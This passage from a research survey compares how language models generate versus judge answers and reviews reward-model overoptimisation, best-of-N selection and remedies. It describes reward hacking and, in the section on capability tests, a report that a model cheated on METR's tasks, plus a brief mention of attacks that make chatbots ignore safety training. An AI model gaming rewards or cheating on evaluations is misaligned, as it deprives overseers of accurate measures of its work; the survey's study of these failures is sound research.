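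| Model | Produces the right answer | Judges correctly | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

The second column is well above the first in every row, but it is close to the third in every row except the last. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest raw gap even though it judges less accurately than chance. So these averages are not evidence that the models recognise more facts than they can produce.

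A real gap appears in the middle range of coverage. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its verdicts were therefore correct 84% of the time on average, compared with the 75% expected if it knew half the scores and guessed on the rest. Davidson and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob arguing about one of these games, where Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about each score separately, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both scores or neither.

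More reasoning did not help much. With reasoning set to medium, GPT 5.4 still produced 45% of the answers. It accepted more true statements, but also slightly more false ones.

The multi-verse state also appeared in a fourth set of records, the weekly Billboard song chart. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

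### Trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues found no gap between judging and generating on factual questions. They sampled 128 answers to each question from models without chatbot training, had each model judge its own answers, and measured how much accuracy improved when they kept only the highly rated ones. On 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. The gain was no larger for the smaller models. Song and colleagues suggested that a model either has a fact or lacks it, so having it judge its own answers adds nothing.

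Davidson and colleagues think the trivia facts were common enough for the model to have become about equally good at generating and judging answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that gets 59% of the questions wrong has not reached that point on most of them. Some questions may have covered facts the model had learned well, and the rest facts it had never been trained on. The model also generated the wrong answers itself, so they were the ones it already rated most plausible.

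Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from judging their own sudoku solutions, even though Song and colleagues used four-by-four grids, which are easy to check. Judging its own solutions raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. A task can be computationally much easier to check than to solve, yet a given model may gain nothing from checking because it still has to carry out the check without mistakes. Song and colleagues guess that most models had seen plenty of checked arithmetic in training but few checked sudokus.

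The smallest models also gained nothing on school mathematics, although they solved some of the problems. For some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator. Zhou and colleagues found the same a year later.

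### Models that create what they do not understand

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that a model which writes as well as a person understands less than that person would. It is the work people cite most readily for the view that language models are better at producing than at judging. But it compares models with humans, so its claim could be true of a model that judges better than it generates.

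In the experiments, people and models did the same tasks in two forms, producing a response and choosing the right one from a list. In 10 of 13 language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing and worse than them at choosing. In the image tasks, the models that chose among pictures were less accurate than people but more accurate than the model that drew the pictures.

Models can judge much less accurately when the wrong options are harder to rule out. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases. The accuracy of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, fell from 100% to about 69% in the same kind of test.

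Those models are now several generations old. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested newer ones on open-ended mathematics at the limit of their ability, using solutions in which human experts had marked every step. Three models judged their own solutions, and each agreed with the experts about more steps than it had got right. This is weak evidence that they judge better than they generate, because a model that approved all its own steps would agree with the experts on exactly the share it had got right. It could beat that share just by rejecting more wrong steps than correct ones. If most of its steps were wrong, rejecting everything would be enough.

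In a few cases, models are also better at generating than judging in absolute terms. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, the parts of a software test that state the correct result, than at telling which existing oracles were correct. It also reports that models can often judge whether a given solution is acceptable, but leave things out when asked to list in advance everything that would be acceptable, so the resulting tests reject correct solutions. Writing an evaluator down is itself a generation task, so a model that judges individual answers well may still be bad at specifying what to reward.

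### Correcting one's own mistakes

If language models judged much better than they generated, they should be able to improve their answers by rereading them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

Replacing rejected answers can lower accuracy even with a positive gap. Suppose each question has only one right answer, and a model gets 80% of them right. On rereading, it rejects 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Discarding the rejected answers helps, because 84% of those it keeps are right. But if the model replaces each rejected answer with a different one, it loses right answers to 8% of the questions. It rejects wrong answers to only 6%, so even if every replacement for those were right, accuracy would fall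 to 78%.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) later reported more favourable results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors partway through models' reasoning, and a range of openly available models often noticed and corrected them. An inserted error may be easier for a model to notice than one it was inclined to make, for the same reason that judges catch weak models' errors more easily. So this result doesn't contradict Huang's as directly as the two titles suggest.

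Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, asked whether training in one skill improves the other. They gave Qwen2.5 models 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Some models earned reward for solving the problems, and others only for judging correctly whether their own solutions were right. Both kinds of training relied on the same answer key. Chen and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of problems, and on judging solutions written by another model:

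| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging, after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging, after training to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving, after training to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues found that training models to judge made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve problems did, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge used roughly a quarter as many tokens. The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge. Their two smaller models fit this conclusion well, but training the largest to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did.

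These results suggest that a model doesn't automatically learn to judge well by learning to generate well. But they don't suggest that judging is especially hard to learn, at least where there is an answer key, because the same amount of direct training was enough.

### Whether a judge has to be able to solve the problem

One reason training a model to judge solutions might help it solve problems is that models often judge by solving. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a judge tends to work out its own solution and compare it with the one it is judging. On hard problems, the judge's own solution is more often wrong, which leads it to reject correct answers. In 39% of the cases where judges rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their reasoning contained this kind of mistake.

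The relationship between judging and solving varies with difficulty. On problems that models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a model's accuracy as a judge rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve problems (correlation above 0.9). On mathematics problems that models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% no matter how capable the judge was, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard verbal reasoning problems, judges did worse than guessing.

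Solving the problem and comparing answers can't be all that judges do, though. A judge that did only this would accept a wrong answer only if it had made the same mistake, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. It seems more likely that judges often accept a wrong answer because it is argued fluently.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. In some failures, the judge repeated the proof's faulty step and approved it. In others, it supplied a missing argument and passed the proof as if the argument had been there.

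Naik and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fairly small difference given how much better the frontier models are at solving such problems. Small models were also capable of more than these figures show. The open model GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 errors when it was run with 12 specialised prompts and an error counted as found if at least one run identified it. But prompts that push a model this hard to look for errors also make it reject correct proofs, in one case 37% of them. When the researchers combined several kinds of prompt and accepted a proof if 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on one set of proofs rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

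Prompts can also make a model judge less accurately. A prompt to check every step strictly lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because it made the model reject correct proofs.

The wording of the question also matters outside mathematics. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three current models as judges of explanations for why a request had been denied. An explanation was valid if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed. When asked whether the explanation's reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly. The probability that a valid explanation was rated above an invalid one, counting ties as half, was at best 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. When the judges were asked whether changing those facts would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and the weakest of the three reached 0.67. The best judge could therefore tell valid explanations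 from invalid ones, but asking about the reasons mostly failed to show it. Finding out which question to trust required an exact way to check the explanations.

As with code reviewers, adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes, and language models often do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that one automated evaluator gave on answers to health questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% that independent mistakes would produce. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share price more than three times as often as chance would predict.

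### Why the gap shrinks when someone uses it

Language models judge better than they generate mainly on facts that appear a moderate number of times in their training data, and on problems they can partly solve whose wrong answers are easy to recognize. On well-known facts, the two abilities are about equal. On obscure facts and very hard problems, a model may lack both. None of these findings cover answers selected for their ability to pass the judge.

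Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers that the models themselves had approved. Within two or three rounds, the gap between judging and generating was close to zero in both large and small models, although the models still made mistakes.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% are wrong in a crude way and 2% are wrong in a subtle way. The judge accepts all the right answers and all the subtle errors, and rejects 90% of the crude ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 91%, a gap of 31 points. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers, a second round of filtering adds 5 points and a third adds less than one. The gains shrink even though the judge has not changed, because nearly all the remaining errors are subtle ones that it accepts.

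Here the model still ends up right 97% of the time, because right answers were common before filtering. On a harder problem, one answer in 10,000 might be right and one in 100 subtly wrong. The same filter would then leave a model whose answers pass every check but are wrong 99% of the time.

Tournaments, in which a model compares its answers in pairs and the winners advance to the next round, had a similar effect. Song and colleagues found that each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, which they attribute to answers that survive because of the judge's errors.

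*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates the effect of selection in a milder case, where scores and real quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The best-scoring of 4,096 candidates is then about 3.6 standard deviations above average in score but only 1.8 in quality, half of what a perfect judge would achieve. More candidates would still bring better answers, but at half the rate a perfect judge would manage. The calculation assumes that the correlation is the same among the very highest scores as everywhere else. A test on a few hundred ordinary answers contains hardly any scores that high, so it can't be used to check this assumption.

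## What happens when a learned evaluator is optimised against

The claim that a mediocre evaluator gets half the benefit of a perfect one when choosing among 4,096 candidates is based on a formula with a short derivation. The formula describes the mildest way an evaluator can fail under selection.

### Selection with a bell curve

Suppose that each candidate has a true quality Q and gets a score S from the evaluator. Both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is ρ. Quality then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

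Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of S. Best-of-N sampling looks only at scores. Z has nothing to do with the scores, so it averages zero for the winning candidate however many candidates there were. This leaves

expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected highest of N scores.

The expected highest of N standard normal draws is 1.77 for 16 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying by ρ gives the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above a random candidate:

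| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

Under these assumptions, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.8 ranks about 80% of random pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.5 ranks about 67%. The weaker evaluator needs 1,000 candidates to do as well as a perfect evaluator does with 12.

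For large N, the expected maximum approaches √(2 ln N). This suggests that an imperfect evaluator needs N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect one that has N. *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, which derives both formulas, reports that the second greatly overestimates the number needed at practical sizes. When ρ is 0.5, the formula gives 65,536 candidates to match a perfect evaluator that has 16, but slightly under 3,000 are enough.

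The highest-scoring output is, on average, worse than its score suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this effect for a score that equals quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, on average half of any advantage in score reflects higher quality. In this model, errors reduce the average quality gained by selecting on score but never turn that gain into a loss.

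Real evaluators do not follow the formula closely. In one of the program-writing tasks in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, at N = 4,096, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.5 found programs only 32% as good as those found by a perfect evaluator.

### Errors with heavy tails

Best-of-N depends almost entirely on the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that about half of the winners at N = 64 come from the top 1% of scores.

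To see how the shape of the errors matters, suppose that half of all answers are right. The evaluator gives right answers a score of 1 and wrong ones a score of 0, plus a random error. The table gives the probability that an answer with a certain score is right, for three kinds of error:

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
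| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer. If they follow a Laplace distribution, the probability of an error falls by the same factor with each extra point, so beyond a certain score the evidence stops getting stronger. Student's t distribution (here with three degrees of freedom) has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is then hardly less likely than an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about whether the answer is right.

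Gui and colleagues prove a general version for errors that are independent of quality, when quality has an upper limit. As the number of candidates N grows, best-of-N approaches the highest possible quality if the errors are normal, and levels off below it if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the selected candidate's expected quality eventually returns to that of a random candidate.

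In the simulations, errors with the heaviest tails caused a decline within 512 candidates at every correlation tested. A higher correlation only made the decline smaller and later. With a lighter-tailed Student's t, no decline appeared by 512 candidates, although the theory implies that one would appear with enough candidates. A test with a few hundred candidates therefore can't establish that an evaluator is safe with more.

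Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't solve this problem. If the scores of the starting policy's replies have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that one reply in a trillion scores above 10,000, and a new policy gives such a reply once in every thousand. Its average score rises by about 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two replies from the starting policy. The new policy's other replies are the same as before, so their quality hasn't improved.

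They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

Best-of-N can't produce the policy in this example, because it multiplies the probability of any reply by at most N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, the selected reply's score grows no faster than a power of log N, and concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. But this bound limits only the score, and for some errors in the same class, Gui's theorem still implies that quality returns to average.

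Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 replies from a chatbot, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for the text that Starling would score highest. The best they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary replies, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot's usual output and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might have found text with a higher score. Still, heavy tails are probably not the main reason why reward models have failed so far.

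### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. Such dependence can cause a decline even when every score follows a bell curve.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let right answers have an average score of μ_c and a standard deviation of σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

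N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose the evaluator's scores for right answers average one point higher than its scores for wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores for wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the evaluator ranks 73% of right-wrong pairs correctly, and N* is about 3,000. If that standard deviation is 1.5, the evaluator still ranks 71% correctly, but N* is only 7. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish these two evaluators. With enough candidates, both would choose a wrong answer almost every time.

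The evaluator's errors plausibly vary more on wrong answers than on right ones. A right answer to a sum leaves little to misjudge, but wrong answers range from gibberish to a polished argument with one false step. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed and largest for the worst candidates, best-of-N can end up doing worse than choosing at random. In one simulated failure of this kind, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

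### Experiments with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many replies, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies.

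As the optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. These curves fitted the improvement in gold score:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

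Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, where the gold score is one standard deviation above its starting point. By 60,000 candidates, a third of that gain is lost.

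The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The decline in the gold score rules out the simple account in which the proxy's score is quality plus independent normal noise, because in that case the gold score could only rise.

Larger proxies did better under both methods, and α and β changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

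Gao and colleagues found some evidence against the worry that a better generator only finds an evaluator's mistakes faster. Their policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, since it started with a higher score. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. However, they compared only two sizes of policy and optimised both with the same methods.

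Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so their KL divergences are not comparable. When the methods are compared at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold model is a reward model of the same design as the proxies, so the experiment measures how far small networks differ from a large one. People may differ from the proxies in ways that the gold model does not.

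### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their mathematical model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any given prompt. After M comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve on the starting one by more than

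σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Optimisation pressure beyond the logarithm of the amount of data therefore brings no benefit and may do harm. If 1% of replies are relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. A curve of the same shape, the square root of a logarithm, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

For best-of-N, where K is about ln N − 1, the formula implies that the number of candidates worth sampling grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. Each doubling of the comparisons brings a smaller improvement than the last. An evaluator that stays reliable under heavy optimisation may therefore need far more data than one that only has to rank ordinary replies.

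Gui and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models fail under moderate selection. They tested 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of task with checkable answers, selecting from up to 32 answers to each prompt. The answers with scores in the top eighth were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two candidates and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, did worse than random selection as soon as they had two candidates to choose from.

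Their results also qualify the complaint that ordinary accuracy tests miss this problem. A reward model's accuracy at ranking typical pairs was almost as good as a direct measurement of its top scores at predicting where a limit on N would help. The two kinds of test can disagree in theory, but they mostly agreed on these models at these values of N.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* found both patterns in artificial programming tasks. In a small task, the quality of programs chosen by a crude evaluator peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell close to its starting level, while choosing programs by running them kept improving the result. In a larger task, the quality of the crude evaluator's choices levelled off without a significant decline, and a stronger learned evaluator was still finding better programs at 4,096 candidates.

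Choosing the outputs that an evaluator rates highest can expose its mistakes even when nothing was written to deceive it. In one test, a language model judged 32 ordinary attempts at each programming problem without running them. On 13% of the problems where the attempts differed in quality, it rated at least one nearly worthless program very highly. Another model was told to write programs that would fool the judge, but these did not get inflated scores, partly because most of them worked.

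### Reward models that cannot train a second agent

A policy can do well even if the reward model that trained it is poor. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) checked for this by freezing a learned reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the new agent should have learned it too.

One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. The first agent and the reward model learned together, using artificial comparisons based on the true reward. Training the first agent for longer between rounds of comparisons made it run better but made the second agent do worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled first agent supplies comparisons mostly between good runs, so the reward model learns little about how an untrained agent's random movements differ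 from the first steps towards running, a distinction the second agent needs when it starts training.

The other task was a small grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave high rewards there by mistake. Some of the second agents earned almost no true reward, although others did better than the first agent.

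These experiments are some of the most direct evidence that a reliable evaluator can be harder to learn than a good policy, since the same training process produced a working policy and an unreliable reward model. However, the tasks were very simple, and the first agent had an advantage because new comparisons kept correcting the reward model while the agent was learning.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error on the training distribution guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy's true value is close to the best possible. But the required error depends on the data, and for any fixed error, some realistic distributions result in a bad policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a reward model is wrong by 0.001 on average. It could be completely wrong about a kind of behaviour that makes up a thousandth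 of its data, and a policy that maximises the learned reward might consist entirely of that behaviour. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from the starting policy.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to all the policy's likely replies, because training relies on differences between those rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those rewards raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

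They tested this on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used another reward model as the true reward. They trained some proxy reward models on comparisons of the policy's own replies, and others on a standard dataset of replies by other models. To get a proxy that was perfectly accurate but uninformative, they compressed the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

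| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

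The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to train policies poorly.

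Accuracy becomes more important as training continues, because improvement against a proxy levels off sooner and the true reward may then fall. The table also shows that the proxy that did best on a standard dataset was right about the policy's own replies only 59% of the time, so choosing reward models by such results is risky. In further experiments, the best reward model for one policy was not always the best for another, so an evaluator's quality partly depends on the generator it is paired with.

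### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this helped about as much as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

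The equivalent for best-of-N is to limit the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. Compared with always using 32 candidates, these limits raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with bad top scores and by 0.9 points across all 65. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-ranked candidates more likely to be chosen, worked about as well. But setting a limit requires answers of known quality, and a better evaluator might have found better answers among the excluded candidates.

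An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, which helps when they make different mistakes. In the two-room task of McKinney and colleagues, an ensemble of five eliminated the failures, and the second agent always did at least as well as the first. The members disagreed about the outer room, so their false rewards partly cancelled out. The first agent's performance hardly changed, so looking only at that agent would have shown no reason to use an ensemble. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports only a partial fix for language models.

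Retraining the evaluator on new samples attacks the problem more directly, because it corrects mistakes where the policy is exploiting them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested this by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs. The reward model was deliberately crude and judged programs by surface features. In some runs, the researchers updated it every 25 steps with new labels for a tenth of the latest programs. "Real reward" in the table is what the programs earned when the researchers ran them on tests, averaged over the last 25 of 400 steps:

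| Source of reward | Evaluator's score | Real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model updated with a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the frozen reward model, real reward reached 0.617 and then collapsed, and the policy ended up writing useless programs about 17 tokens long. Updating the reward model prevented most of this damage. Updates based on real test results worked better than those based on another model's judgments, but the table reports only one run of each kind. Even the policy trained on test results finished well below its peak of 0.687, so errors in the evaluator can't account for the whole decline.

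It is less clear which samples to label. In the artificial programming tasks, 300 labels on the programs that the evaluator had ranked highest helped more than 3,000 labels on random ones. On real Python problems, however, 720 labels on top-ranked programs helped slightly less than 720 on random ones. The researchers could not explain the difference. Growing disagreement between the reward model and the test results did not give early warning of over-optimisation in this experiment, although the researchers had hoped it would.

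In all of these retraining experiments, a computer could check new samples in moments by running a program. The outcome of a thirty-year investment plan can't be observed for decades, so new samples of such plans could be labelled only with opinions about how well they would do.

### Cheating on capability tests

Evaluators can also be unreliable when they are used to measure a model. METR, which tests frontier AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It calls this the model's time horizon and expresses it as the time a skilled person would need for the task. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

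The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both describe the same attempts by the same model. Automatic scoring of finished work was evidently not enough to determine what the model had achieved, even on tasks that experts had designed to be scorable. The model might have recognised that it was cheating, so this doesn't mean that it was worse at judging than at acting.

### Testing generators in the same way

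The comparison so far has been somewhat unfair to evaluators, because the experiments look for an evaluator's worst mistakes, while people usually judge a generator by its typical output. If an adversary could choose the generator's inputs or select among its outputs, the generator might look just as fragile.

Kwa and colleagues attacked the Starling reward model with a faster version of a method used on generators to find text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. They found only modest overscoring. One search of one model is not much evidence, but it gives no reason to think that evaluators are especially easy to attack. Even superhuman Go programs, whose policies are generators, lose to opponents trained to exploit them.

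Best-of-32 sampling gives an evaluator 32 chances to make a serious mistake. If a generator answered correctly 90% of the time and an adversary could pick the worst of 32 independent answers, the adversary would find a wrong one 97% of the time.

As in Gao's argument about generated faces, evaluators undergo this kind of test in normal use, whereas a generator usually faces an adversary only if somebody decides to attack it. By the same reasoning, an evaluator has a much easier job if it only monitors ordinary output and nobody selects or trains on its scores. Reliability under optimisation therefore depends partly on how people use a model, not only on whether it generates or judges.

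Generators face a similar problem on long tasks, even without an adversary. An agent that has to get 32 steps in a row right, with a 90% chance of success at each, finishes about 3% of the time. It can do better if it notices its mistakes in time to undo them, but that requires an evaluator.

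## Value functions and policies in games and robot control

To notice a mistake in time to undo it, an agent has to estimate how an unfinished task will turn out. A value function makes this estimate. In a game, it is the only evaluator a program has to learn, because the rules determine who has won.

Games therefore separate the difficulty of predicting consequences from the difficulty of specifying what is wanted. A reward model that gives a bad investment plan a high score may have wrongly predicted the plan's effects or wrongly represented the investor's preferences. A chess program that overrates a position can only have made the first kind of error. If the program estimates a 70% chance of winning, people can measure the error in that estimate by having it play a thousand games from that position and counting the wins. Many simulated robot tasks have the same advantage, because the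 simulator records whether the robot reached its goal.

### Learning values and moves from the same games

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared learning to evaluate with learning to act. They took positions from a million games on the website Lichess, had the chess engine Stockfish 16 label them, and trained three networks of the same design:

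- The action-value network predicts the chance of winning after a given move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the highest.
- The state-value network predicts the chance of winning from a given position. To play, it scores the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- The imitation network predicts which move Stockfish considers best, and plays the move it finds most probable.

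The ratings below come from games between the three networks, with the imitation network set to zero:

| Network | Puzzles solved | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Imitation | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position with 30 legal moves provides 30 action values but only one state value and one best move, so the same games gave the action-value network about 30 times as many examples. When every network had 40 million examples, the action-value network's lead over the state-value network disappeared, but both still beat the imitation network easily. A 264-point Elo lead corresponds to a match score of about 82%.

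Learning to evaluate produced a better player than learning to act when both used the same amount of data. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a best-move label contains less information. The label is the same whether the second-best move is almost as good or loses immediately. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the legal moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

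The value networks also need more computation during a game, since they run once for every legal move and the imitation network runs only once. But the imitation labels took more computation to produce. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each state value, but to find the best move it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. All the labels came from an engine that could already evaluate positions well, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to learn values without such an engine.

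### Policy, value and search together

The Go program AlphaGo combined a policy network and a value network with a search through possible continuations. Its successor AlphaZero and the open project Leela Chess Zero use the same combination in chess. The policy network suggests which moves to explore, and the value network judges the positions that the search reaches. Ruoss and colleagues rated each network alone and then the full program, which simulated 400 continuations before each move:

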